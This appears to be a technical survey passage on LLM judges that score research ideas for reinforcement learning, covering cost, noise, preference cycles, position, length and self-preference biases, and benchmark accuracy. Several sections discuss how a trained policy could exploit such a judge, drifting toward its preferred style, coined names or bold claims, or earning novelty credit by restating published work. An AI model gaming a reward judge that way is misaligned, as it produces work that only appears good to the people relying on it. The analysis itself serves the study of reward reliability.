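The table gives the number of judge calls for eight outputs. The last two columns come from *RankBuffer*, which compared five of the methods using the same policy, judge and 4,000 groups of outputs.

| Method | Calls for eight outputs | Outputs in each call | Judge tokens (millions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | 8 | 1 | 25 | 53.1 |
| One random reference | 7 | 2 | – | – |
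| Every pair, once | 28 | 2 | 188 | 56.4 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 2 | 157 | 56.8 |
| Seeded knockout, both orders | 28 | 2 | 155 | 57.5 |
| Buffer of earlier outputs | about 9 | 1 plus the buffer, or those in one gap | 89 | 57.3 |
| Every pair, four times | 112 | 2 | – | – |
| Whole group together | 1 | up to 8 | – | – |

The number of calls is a poor guide to how many tokens or how much time a method uses. The buffer method makes barely more calls than pointwise scoring but uses three and a half times as many tokens, because the judge has to process the buffer again for every new answer. Time can differ even more. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, training took 59.7 hours with a single knockout and 11.5 hours with pointwise scores, although the knockout needs one call fewer per group. Each knockout call contains two long reports instead of one, and each round can't start until the previous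 round's winners are known.

The four comparative methods with scores in the table scored within about a point of each other and at least three points above pointwise scoring. A second version of comparing every pair scored 57.7, so two versions of the same method differed by more than the four methods in the table did. Whether a method is comparative or pointwise seems to matter more than which tournament it uses, at least with this evaluator.

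### Steadier rewards and truer rewards

Pointwise scores can be very unstable. When Zhang and colleagues had a judge score the same outputs repeatedly, the random variation in the scores was about as large as the differences between outputs in a group.

Ranking a group of outputs together gives steadier rewards. *Prioritizing the Best* computed every reward four times, for 500 prompts with eight outputs each, and group ranking lowered the variance from 0.026 to 0.016. The standard deviation of this random variation fell from about 0.16 to 0.13, on a scale one point wide.

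Repeating a judgement reveals only the errors that change between repeats. A judge that ranked research ideas by word count, or put all eight in the same tier, would give rewards with zero variance across repeats. The training result, 54.7% against 52.3%, is better evidence that the groupwise rewards were also more accurate on those problems. But the judge in that experiment only had to rank outputs that a program had already found correct, and research ideas have no such check.

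*Ordinal Credit Assignment* had judges compare descriptions of simulated landings and checked their rankings against a hand-written reward. When one of the two landers had crashed, the judges always ranked the pair correctly. When one had come to rest and the other had run out of time, they agreed with the reward only 62–66% of the time. The paper attributes this to details in the reward that were missing from the goal given to the judges. Their preference was reasonable given that goal, so asking them again would mostly have produced the same answer.

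### When verdicts form a cycle

A judge that compares pairs separately can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No scores can reproduce these verdicts, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that preferences can come from a reward function only if they contain no cycles.

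The share-of-wins formula still gives each output a number when the judge's preferences form a cycle. In a cycle of three, every output wins one of its two comparisons, so all get 1/2 and the policy learns nothing. In a larger group, the policy can learn something wrong. Suppose four ideas, from best to worst, are A, B, C and D, and the judge's only mistake is to prefer C to A. Then A, B and C each win two of their three comparisons and D wins none, which gives the first three an advantage of +0.58 and D −1.73. If all six verdicts had been correct, A would have had +1.34 and C −0.45. The mistake erases the difference between A and C and makes training encourage C instead of discouraging it.

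Liu and colleagues found cycles in 5.0% of groups of four with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Choosing the winner of each pair at random would produce a cycle in 62.5% of such groups. The rate should be higher in groups of eight, which contain 56 sets of three, compared with 4 in a group of four.

The repair looks for an order that agrees with as many verdicts as possible, then discards the verdicts that contradict it. If five outputs have the order A, B, C, D, E and the only wrong verdict is that E beats B, every cycle includes that verdict, and dropping it restores the order. The repair can't identify the wrong verdict when three outputs form a cycle, because dropping any one of the three verdicts removes the cycle. Using the repair in training raised the Arena-Hard score from 51.6 to 52.9, a gain not much larger than the uncertainty.

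Liu and colleagues attribute cycles mainly to random errors. A consistent bias doesn't create them, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer puts the answers in a perfectly coherent order. Removing cycles therefore makes verdicts more consistent without correcting that kind of bias. Some cycles may not be errors at all. Take three ideas with these rankings:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
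|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | A | B | C |
| Feasibility | B | C | A |
| Likely impact | C | A | B |

A judge that picks whichever idea is better on two of the three criteria will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A every time. Discarding one of these verdicts would rank the ideas arbitrarily. Scoring each idea by its share of wins rates all three equally, which seems more sensible.

### What evenly spaced ranks discard

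Even a correct ranking doesn't show how much better one output is than the next. GRPO discards the overall size of the differences in a group, but with numerical scores it keeps their proportions. Evenly spaced ranks lose these proportions too, as does each output's share of wins when the verdicts are consistent. The table shows the effect on one outstanding idea and three ordinary ones, assuming their true quality could be measured.

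| Idea | True quality | Advantage from quality | Advantage from rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | +1.73 | +1.34 |
| B | 5.0 | −0.52 | +0.45 |
| C | 4.9 | −0.58 | −0.45 |
| D | 4.8 | −0.63 | −1.34 |

Ranking gives A a smaller advantage and encourages B, which scores only 0.2 points higher than D. Because of that difference, it discourages D about as strongly as it encourages A.

Keeping the gaps in quality between responses would help only if the judge could measure them, and the noise in pointwise scores suggests that it often can't. *Prioritizing the Best* compared four ways of converting a ranking into rewards, including evenly spaced steps and a steeper scale that favours the top places. The final results ranged only from 53.2% to 54.7%. But all four conversions used only the order, so this doesn't show how much reliable information about the gaps would help.

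Allowing ties recovers a little of that information, because the judge can mark a difference as negligible. In the safety training by Agarwal and colleagues, the share of pairs that the judge called equal rose from about half to three quarters as the agent's attempts became more alike. But a tie can only show that a gap is small. If a few research ideas are worth far more than the rest, as the uneven distribution of citations suggests, a breakthrough still gets the same rank-based reward as any other idea that ranks first.

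## Position, length and self-preference bias when outputs are compared side by side

Any method that turns comparisons into rewards passes on the judge's preferences, including those unrelated to quality. Of these, researchers have most often measured position bias, length bias and self-preference (a tendency to favour text written by the judge itself or by similar models). The results differ widely between judges, and sometimes between two tests of the same judge.

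### The first measurements

The standard tests come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). To measure position bias, the team had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 chatbot questions twice, so that the two answers were about equally good, and showed each pair to the judge models in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Claude-v1 for 23.8%. Claude-v1 picked the first answer both times for 75% of the pairs. Renaming the two assistants raised its consistency to 56.2%, so part of its bias was towards the name "Assistant A" rather than the first position.

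To test for length bias, the team took 23 answers with a numbered list and added a rephrased copy of the list, with no new information, before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the longer version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. The team left open whether the models favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one, but both also favoured some other models. Even so, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

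### Position bias in newer judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench with their built-in reasoning switched off. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first slot's share of wins was from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which therefore chose one slot about 69% of the time. Repeating the same call would not have exposed Qwen's bias, because its verdicts were almost the same in every run.

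Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average of this kind. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles and four judges compare the summaries, which were nearly equal in length. In one setting, when each pair was shown in both orders, GPT-OSS-120b chose whichever summary came first both times for 11.3% of the pairs and whichever came second both times for 12.3%. Its bias would be only 0.005 by Norman and colleagues' measure, yet the winner depended on the order for nearly a quarter of the pairs. Across all judges and settings, the share of pairs whose winner depended on the order ranged from 24% to 53%.

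The position a judge favours can depend on the prompt's layout. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52.3% of pairs and the second in both orders for 1.0%. When the article came after them, the figures were 7.2% and 25.5%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, judges favoured the summary next to the article. A judge that reads a seed paper along with two research ideas might likewise favour the idea next to the paper.

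Position bias also varies with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' test, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that the same model strongly preferred the second slot when comparing summaries. In 794 of the 908 pairs where its verdict depended on the order, it chose the second text both times. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), where eight judges compared chatbot responses containing advertisements, swapping the order produced inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average. On one set of long texts in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 78.7% of the pairs.

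*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) concluded instead that position bias is now negligible, after finding a bias of at most 0.04 in five judges. But each test pair consisted of two identical texts, and the judges could declare a tie. The judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 also passed that test, but failed when the answers were merely similar.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't find a difference in quality. Their direct evidence is weak, since the pairs with inconsistent verdicts were hardly more alike than the others. If they are right, position bias should be especially strong when a judge compares several ideas from one policy on one prompt, because those ideas are likely to be similar in quality.

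### How strongly judges favour length

Before Zarei and colleagues controlled length in their experiment, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners averaged only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. Some of this preference may have been sound judgement, because a longer summary can include another fact.

Soumik separated length from content with 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. Soumik's score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Norman and colleagues instead calculated the correlation between length difference and verdict on MT-Bench. Five judges appear in both studies.

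| Judge | Correlation with length on MT-Bench | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

Length bias appears to have disappeared in the first column, but it appears large for three of the five judges in the second. The choice of pairs probably explains the difference. MT-Bench answers come from models as unequal as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, so quality may decide most verdicts regardless of length. The pairs with padded answers have no difference in quality to decide the verdict. A GRPO group is probably closer to the second case, because its outputs all come from the same policy.

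Formatting influenced the judges more than length did in Soumik's data. Given the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings and bullet points, all five judges leaned towards markdown, with scores from +0.10 to +0.76. Two human annotators preferred markdown 57% of the time on a sample of the pairs, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

### Whether judges prefer their own writing

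A judge that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may be the best. To distinguish between these, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how different judges ranked the same medical answers. Every judge showed some self-preference; Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, ranked its own answer 1.24 places too high. The result also depends on whether self-preference is measured by scores or by ranks. Terra, a GPT judge, scored its own answer 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the comparison with other judges would predict, yet ranked it above 93.7% of the competing answers. This can happen when a strict judge marks down other answers even more than its own.

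Other studies found little or no self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), seven of ten judges rated their own selections above those of other models, but no significant self-preference remained after the analysis controlled for quality and excluded two judges that discriminated poorly. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's verdicts on tool use with a program's. GPT-5.4 overrated its own outputs by 0.012, within the range of its errors on four other models' outputs.

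A judge's weakness at a task can also look like self-preference, because a model that gets a problem wrong tends to approve the same wrong answer when grading. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by using other models of matched ability. This removed 98.8% of the apparent self-preference on one mathematics benchmark, but on a broad multiple-choice test, seven of eleven models still showed a significant effect, and the Qwen2.5 models did so consistently. This is relevant to Scientific Thinker, whose policy and judge both come from the Qwen family.

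Every output in a GRPO group has the same author, so a bonus for Qwen's writing would cancel out. The judge could still favour the ideas that most resemble its own style, and the policy might then drift towards that style. Studies that compare different authors don't measure this directly.

### Does comparing make the biases worse?

On ordinary answers, judges seem to agree with humans more when they compare answers side by side than when they score them separately. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested the same judges both ways on MT-Bench and on LLMBar-Adversarial, an adversarial set of 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other is attractive but doesn't. The table shows the judges' agreement with the human labels.

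| Judge | MT-Bench, separate | MT-Bench, side by side | Adversarial, separate | Adversarial, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

On MT-Bench, every judge did better when it compared answers side by side than when it assessed them separately first, but on the adversarial set every judge did worse. GPT-3.5 scored below chance there, so the attractive answers were misleading it. In one pair, the instruction asked for an example of artificial intelligence, and one answer described a robot vacuum cleaner while the other listed about a dozen applications. When GPT-3.5 compared the two, it praised the list for its breadth. When it assessed them separately first, it pointed out that the list didn't give the single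 example requested. With GPT-4o, the loss on the adversarial set shrank to about two points, which may mean that stronger judges are less easily distracted.

Jeong and colleagues read the judge's explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 explanations correctly described the weaknesses of the answer the judge still chose.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily a change of style can reverse a verdict. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. When the judge evaluated the answers again, its preference flipped in about 35% of cases if it compared them side by side and about 9% if it scored them separately. The team combined verdicts from both orders, so position bias doesn't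 explain the difference. The side-by-side flip rate fell only from 38.0% for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to 32.3% for one with 72 billion.

A second experiment used pairs of answers that differed in style but followed all their formatting instructions equally well, which a program confirmed. When the judges scored each answer separately, 85% to 93% of the pairs tied. When they compared the answers side by side, they called only 2% to 7% of the pairs ties, although the prompt allowed ties and told them to consider only formatting.

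The 35% and 9% that Tripathi and colleagues report for MT-Bench measure how often verdicts changed, not how accurate they were. If most answers tie on a scale, changes in style will rarely alter the verdict, but small real improvements may be just as unlikely to alter it, and flip rates don't show how many such improvements a judge would miss. Some rewrites may also have been better answers. The adversarial results are more convincing evidence about accuracy, because side-by-side verdicts were wrong more often in those tests.

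In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) responded by training a judge to give consistent verdicts in both formats and to ignore changes in order, length and layout. Agreement with human labels on one test rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. But a judge can be consistent across formats and still be inaccurate, for example if it favours assertive answers in both.

The two sides largely describe different kinds of pairs. Comparing answers helps the judge see small differences when the better answer looks at least as good as the other, but it draws attention to appearance when the worse answer looks better. Early in training, a policy's outputs are ordinary answers like those in MT-Bench, but if the judge favors surface features, later groups will contain more outputs like the adversarial ones. Any advantage that comparison shows on ordinary answers may therefore shrink as training goes on.

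### Comparing papers for peer review

The closest evidence to research ideas comes from researchers at Stanford and Emory. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Replication to Redesign*, had GPT-4o mini choose between randomly paired submissions to machine-learning conferences. They combined the verdicts with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each paper a quality score β and assumes that

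probability that paper i beats paper j = 1 / (1 + e^−(βi − βj))

The fitted scores are the ones that make the observed verdicts most likely. For the 2024 ICLR conference, which had 7,158 submissions, the team selected the top-ranked papers, matching the number the conference had accepted. Those papers averaged 20.00 citations, compared with 19.36 for the papers human reviewers accepted, 11.41 for papers chosen using GPT-4o mini's ratings and 8.56 for a random selection. The ratings did poorly because most of them were 6 or 7 out of 10.

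However, the test favored comparisons. The three million comparisons come to about 840 per paper, while each rating was based on three reviews and a summary of them. With only about a thousand comparisons in total, the ranking was no better than chance. In a group of eight ideas, each idea takes part in seven comparisons.

The ranking's top papers were also closer in topic to other submissions than the human reviewers' top papers were, which suggests a bias against novel subjects. It accepted 56% of robotics papers, compared with 32% for human reviewers, and 12% of learning-theory papers, compared with 50%. Ten institutions produced 37.2% of its top selections, compared with 26.7% of the human ones. The prompt had no field for authors or affiliations, so the judge was probably responding to something associated with prestigious institutions, such as their topics, their writing or the scale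 of their experiments.

Zhang and colleagues compared these preferences with those of human reviewers, not the rating system, so the comparison format isn't necessarily the cause. A policy trained on such judgments could still learn to propose applied work on familiar topics, and its ideas might well score higher in a citation forecast as a result.

### Swapping or shuffling the order

Zheng and colleagues proposed two remedies for position bias. The cautious one is to judge each pair in both orders, count a win only if the verdicts agree, and otherwise record a tie. The other is to judge each pair once, in random order, which takes half as many judgments.

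Showing two ideas in random order cancels a judge's position bias on average, but not its length bias. For example, suppose ideas X and Y are equally good, but X has 150 words and Y has 200. One judge picks whichever idea is in the first slot 70% of the time, so with random order it picks X and Y equally often on average. Another is unaffected by position but picks the longer idea 60% of the time, so it still favors Y.

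| Judge | Y's chance of winning when X is first | When Y is first | In random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the first slot | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Favours length | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Over 1,000 such comparisons, the first judge picks Y about 500 times, typically give or take 16, and the second picks it about 600 times. The first judge's position bias only adds noise, because Y comes first half the time. The second judge's length bias is weaker, but it favors Y in every comparison because Y is always the longer idea, so it is the only one of the two biases that trains the policy in the wrong direction.

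Judging both orders doesn't remove length bias either. If the second judge's two verdicts are independent, it picks Y twice in 36% of cases, X twice in 16%, and each once in 48%. If a split counts as half a win for each output, Y's average score is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60, the same as before.

If a program lists ideas from shortest to longest, a judge's preference for the first slot becomes a preference for short ideas. Random order avoids this, but the position bias still adds noise, which weakens the useful signal. For example, if a judge would otherwise pick the better idea 80% of the time but position decides half its verdicts, it picks the better idea only 65% of the time under random order.

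Judging both orders avoids much of that noise but doubles the number of judge calls, from 28 to 56 for a group of eight. It can also leave few pairs decided. In Zarei and colleagues' worst case, 53% of the pairs would become ties, some of them only because the judge couldn't tell which output was better. The gain in accuracy may also be modest. In Soumik's tests on MT-Bench, swapping alone raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human votes by 4.7 percentage points, and even that gain was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

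When Zarei and colleagues let judges answer "equal" under the ordinary prompt, total disagreement between the two orders rose in six of eight settings, often because a judge answered "equal" in one order and named a winner in the other. Disagreement fell by 44% to 65% when judges had this option and also assessed the summaries on separate criteria, first writing an analysis for each criterion. However, the judges then named the same winner in both orders for only 9% to 29% of the comparisons.

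### Controlling length and changing the judge

To control length, Zarei and colleagues had a program count each summary's words and return the summary for revision until it came within 10% of a target. Asking for a given length wasn't enough, because GPT-OSS-120b's first drafts met the target 60% of the time and GLM-4.5-Air's only 7%. The control cut the average gap between winner and loser to about one word and removed most of the association between length and winning, but the longer summary still won 57% of decided comparisons.

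Revising every output up to 100 times, as the experiment allowed, would take a lot of compute during training. Ou and colleagues' self-judging experiment counted only comparisons between outputs of similar length, which takes less compute but discards the verdicts on all other pairs. A strict length limit can also penalise an idea that needs more space to explain its experiment. Even when outputs are equally long, the judge can still reward confident phrasing or formatting.

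Using a judge from a different model family than the policy removes the most direct source of self-preference, but not the preferences that families share. The judges with the strongest preference for markdown in Soumik's study came from Google, Anthropic and Meta, so replacing one with another would have left a policy with much the same incentive to use markdown. A jury drawn from several families has the same limit, because averaging weakens only the preferences its members don't share.

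## How often model judges pick the better research idea

How much these biases distort the rewards for research ideas depends on how often the judge picks the better idea. Researchers measure this using pairs of ideas where they already know which is better, based on peer reviews, citation counts, expert choices or experimental results. Untrained judges do only a little better than guessing when the answers come from reviews or citations.

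### Reviews, citations and expert choices as answer keys

In November 2026, Xin and colleagues released IdeaRewardBench, a set of 3,056 test items that each contain two or four ideas in a known order of quality. Most of the ideas come from real papers. A language model, GLM-5.2, reduced each paper to a card with a title, a research question, motivations, methods and an experiment plan. It removed the results and any names the researchers had coined, and rewrote the text as a research proposal.

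Peer review determines which idea counts as better in 1,865 items. A typical pair contains an accepted and a rejected conference submission from the same research area, with average reviewer scores at least half a point apart. Another 1,091 items pair papers on nearly the same topic from the same three months, and the better paper is the one that gathered citations at least twice as fast. For the last 100, two AI researchers chose the better idea. Half of those pairs compare a human idea with a model's, and the rest compare two models' ideas.

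A paper can succeed because of good execution rather than a good idea, so its outcome is an imperfect label for the idea on the card. To check the labels, two annotators ranked the cards in 200 items without seeing the outcomes, and their top choice matched the label 84.5% of the time. Unless the annotators recognised some of the papers, a careful reader can do far better than the model judges did using only the information on the cards.

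| Evaluator | Review pairs | Citation pairs | Human against model | Model against model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 62.8% | 57.6% | 81% | 91% |
| GLM-5.2 | 60.6% | 58.1% | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 79% | 82% |
| Scientific Judge | 51.6% | 60.6% | 20% | 52% |
| IdeaReward (8 billion parameters) | 67.8% | 72.4% | 98% | 94% |

Guessing would score 50% in every column. Excluding IdeaReward, which Xin and colleagues trained themselves, the table's best scores on review and citation pairs are also the best among the 23 existing evaluators they ran on the full benchmark. Several of the other evaluators search the literature or work through many steps, but none of these specialised systems scored above 59.3% on the review pairs.

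Ties partly explain the judges' low accuracy. The ordinary chat models scored each card separately from 1 to 10, and language-model evaluators that give whole-number scores often tied on more than 40% of pairs. Each tie earns half a point, which pulls accuracy towards 50%. A judge that ties on 40% of pairs and has an accuracy of 58% picks correctly on about 63% of the pairs it doesn't tie on. Direct comparison would remove most ties, but EvoScientist, which uses GLM-5.2 to compare ideas in pairs, scored 59.3% on the review pairs, slightly less than GLM-5.2 did by scoring the cards separately.

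IdeaReward did better because of its training data. Xin and colleagues trained it on 19,670 pairs of ideas, mostly from older reviews and citation counts. The rest were synthetic, and some of these paired a proposal with one that a model had deliberately made less novel, feasible, significant or clear. IdeaReward learned from comparisons, through the Bradley–Terry model, but it scores each idea alone. Given four ideas, it picked the best about 41% of the time, whether reviews or citations determined which was best. The best existing evaluators reached 37% on reviews and 34% on citations, and guessing gives 25%.

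IdeaReward's 98% score on human-against-model pairs needs more caution, because the human idea counted as better by default in some of the synthetic training pairs. The model might have learned only to recognise human work. To test this, the team built 60 pairs in which a weak human idea met a stronger one from a model. A judge that always picked the human idea would score zero on these pairs, but IdeaReward scored 76.7%. It may still favour human ideas somewhat, but that preference can't explain most of its verdicts.

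### Published ideas that pass for new ones

Xin and colleagues also made cards from 50 papers published between January and October 2025 and asked four evaluators to rate their novelty. Since the papers were already public, a good evaluator should have given them low scores. ARIS, the most accurate of the four, still rated 42% of the ideas as novel, and Intern-Atlas rated all of them novel.

Poor search is only part of the problem. ARIS and InnoEval can both search the web, but ARIS found the original paper for 48% of the ideas and InnoEval for 14%. Intern-Atlas, which searches a graph of the literature, retrieved the original for 80% of them but still judged them novel. If a judge like this supplied the reward, a policy could be rewarded for novelty when it restated a paper from its training data.

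### Why Scientific Judge scores 82.7% on one test and 51.6% on another

The 30-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge, which learned from citation counts, was 82.7% accurate on the main test run by its developers, Tong and colleagues. The 4-billion-parameter version, which supplied the rewards for Scientific Thinker, scored 77.3%. On Xin and colleagues' citation pairs, Scientific Judge scored 60.6%. They do not state which size they ran, but this is almost 17 points below even the smaller version's score. The real gap is wider because Tong and colleagues scored more strictly, requiring the right answer in both orders of each pair.

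| | Scientific Judge's own tests | IdeaRewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Citation gap | At least 2 to 1, and at least 32 citations | At least 2 to 1 per day, with 30 or more for the winner |
| Topics in citation pairs | Same arXiv subcategory | Same category and nearly the same topic |
| Review gap | Top tenth against bottom tenth, median 6.1 points | At least 0.5 points |
| Text | Original title and abstract | Anonymised proposal without results |
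| Accuracy by guessing | 25% | 50% |

The gap between winner and loser in the citation pairs is similar in both tests, so it doesn't explain the drop. Field and date don't explain it either, because Tong and colleagues measured 84.0% accuracy for the small judge and 85.7% for the large one on computer-science papers from 2025. They put the better paper first in 500 of the 1,000 main test pairs. Xin and colleagues do not say whether they showed Scientific Judge each pair in both orders, so position bias may have affected its score.

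Topic probably matters more. The popularity of a problem doesn't help a judge choose between two papers that address nearly the same one. But citation training raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points even when Tong and colleagues matched pairs by topic, or by author and institution, so Scientific Judge has learned more than which problems are popular.

The biggest difference is in the texts being judged. Scientific Judge was trained on abstracts that included system names and results, and its reasoning sometimes relied on a paper's fame. Xin and colleagues gave it long proposals without those clues, all with the same date. They also told it to consider novelty, feasibility, significance, clarity and the chance of an acceptable paper, which is a different task from predicting citations. The missing names and results probably account for much of the drop in accuracy, but confirming this would require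 an experiment that changed only the text. An idea generated by a policy falls between the abstracts and the proposals, since it can have a catchy name and invented results but no fame.

Scientific Judge's developers report accuracies of 79.4% for the small version and 88.5% for the large one on pairs drawn from conference reviews. These scores are probably high because the pairs set some of the best-rated submissions against some of the worst. Scientific Judge could hardly separate ordinary accepted papers from ordinary rejected ones, with an accuracy of 51.6%.

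Scientific Judge scored only 20% on human-against-model pairs. That is 10 correct verdicts out of 50, and a judge that guessed would do so badly about once in 84,000 attempts, so Scientific Judge must have been responding to something that usually accompanied the idea the experts rejected. General-purpose reward models also scored between 8% and 41% on these pairs, and Xin and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards model-written text. That explanation works only if the experts usually chose the human idea, and the team doesn't report how often they did. If they chose it in 80% of the pairs, a judge that always picked the model's idea would score 20%.

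The cards may have contributed to this bias, because they left out the human ideas' coined names but could keep those of the models' ideas. In one published example, the human card has a plain descriptive title, while the model's card introduces a "Structured Reasoning Reward Model" with its own acronym. A judge trained on citations could well score an idea higher for having a name like that.

A fixed bonus for model-written text would cancel out within a GRPO group, but a bonus for names or bold claims would not, because some of the group's eight ideas contain more of them than others. On pairs of model-written ideas, which most resemble such a group, Scientific Judge agreed with the experts 26 times out of 50. The sample is small, but it gives a reason to doubt that human experts would favor Scientific Thinker's ideas as strongly as the language-model jury did.

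### Predicting which idea works

In a May 2026 study, Mule and colleagues compared research ideas by their experimental results instead of by reviews or citations, which record other researchers' opinions of a paper. They collected 11,488 pairs of methods from 724 public leaderboards for language-processing tasks. The judge read descriptions of the task and both methods, without names or results, and predicted which method had scored higher. GPT-5 was right on 61.1% of the 869 test pairs. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 20.1% before training and 77.1% after.

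These figures look similar to those from IdeaRewardBench, but guessing gives 25% here, because the answer again had to be right in both orders. A pair with inconsistent verdicts scores zero under this rule, but it would score half a point on average under ordinary accuracy, which counts each verdict separately. GPT-5's ordinary accuracy is therefore between 61.1%, if it was wrong in both orders on every pair it failed, and 80.6%, if it was wrong in only one order on each. The fine-tuned model gave consistent verdicts on more than 85% of pairs, so its ordinary accuracy is between 77% and 85%.

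A judge whose errors are mostly random should do better when the gap in results between two ideas is wide. The fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 70.9% on the closest pairs to 84.6% on the widest, while GPT-5's fell from 61.9% to 56.0%. The widest group had only 91 pairs, but the pattern suggests that GPT-5 was misreading some ideas rather than struggling with close pairs.

Some of the fine-tuned model's skill was specific to its training data. On 705 newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and chemistry, its score fell to 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's 46.0%. Most of the trained models also favoured the more recent method when the gap in time was wide. This preference is reasonable on a leaderboard, where later methods usually beat earlier ones. But if a model is comparing eight ideas written at the same time, the preference could only reward those that sound more up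 to date.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* describes a trained system that picked the better idea in 77% of pairs from conference papers. OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing on those pairs. The trained system's accuracy fell to 63.6% on unpublished ideas, including some from an AI agent. This lower figure is more relevant to judging a policy's new ideas.

### A tournament of ideas, and what happened in the laboratory

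Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, used a model judge to choose ideas for human experts to review. Their agent wrote 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics, but only about 200 per topic were distinct. They ranked these in a Swiss-system tournament, in which each round pairs ideas with similar scores and the winner of each pair gains a point. Five rounds for 200 ideas take 500 comparisons, instead of the 19,900 needed to compare every pair.

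The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had picked the accepted paper in 71.4% of pairs of conference submissions rewritten as proposals. The team chose to use five rounds after having the judge rank 1,200 submissions. The average review score of the judge's top ten exceeded that of its bottom ten by 0.56 points after one round, 1.73 after five and 1.30 after six, so some of the apparent benefit of the fifth round was probably luck.

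On the study's own ideas, the judge's agreement with the expert reviewers fell to 53.3%. This test covered only the best and worst quarters of the ideas, about 60 in all, so chance could shift the figure by six points. The experts also often disagreed with each other, with one half of the reviewers agreeing with the other half 56.1% of the time, compared with 71.9% for conference papers. Their judgments can still be informative, since two groups that are each right 67% of the time, with independent errors, agree in only 56% of cases, but no judge can score very high against labels this noisy.

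Si and colleagues warn that replacing reviewers with a model may mean "trading variance for bias", because a model can be more consistent than people while relying on misleading cues. Their own results support the concern. One of the researchers selected 49 ideas by hand, only 17 of which were also chosen in the tournament. The hand-selected ideas averaged an overall score of 5.34 out of 10, compared with 4.85 for those chosen in the tournament.

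The follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested the experts' own judgement. The team recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from a model, and compared review scores before and after. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* gives the average changes:

| Score | Model-written ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
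| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The model-written ideas lost significantly more points than the human ideas on all four scores. Before the experiments, reviewers expected the model-written ideas to be more effective, rating them 6.00 against 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterwards, they rated the model-written ideas lower, at 4.13 against 4.78, though that difference was not significant. Reviewers may hold a finished study to a stricter standard, which would explain why the human ideas also lost 0.63 points overall. The model-written ideas lost 1.35 points more than that.

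Experts who read only proposals had therefore consistently overrated one kind of idea, and a judge that imitated them perfectly would do the same. Presentation may also influence experts. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared proposals from models of similar strength and preferred the longer one 53% to 59% of the time, depending on the criterion. Some of that preference may be justified, because the experts' judgments of overall quality were closely tied to how specific a proposal was.

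### What 60% accuracy means for a reward

If a judge picks the better of two ideas 60% of the time, the better idea gains a net 20 wins in every 100 comparisons (60 wins minus 40 losses). A perfect judge would give it 100, so the 60% judge's reward favours better ideas only a fifth as strongly. Experimenters weakened the reward by the same proportion when they inverted 40% of the rewards in mathematics training.

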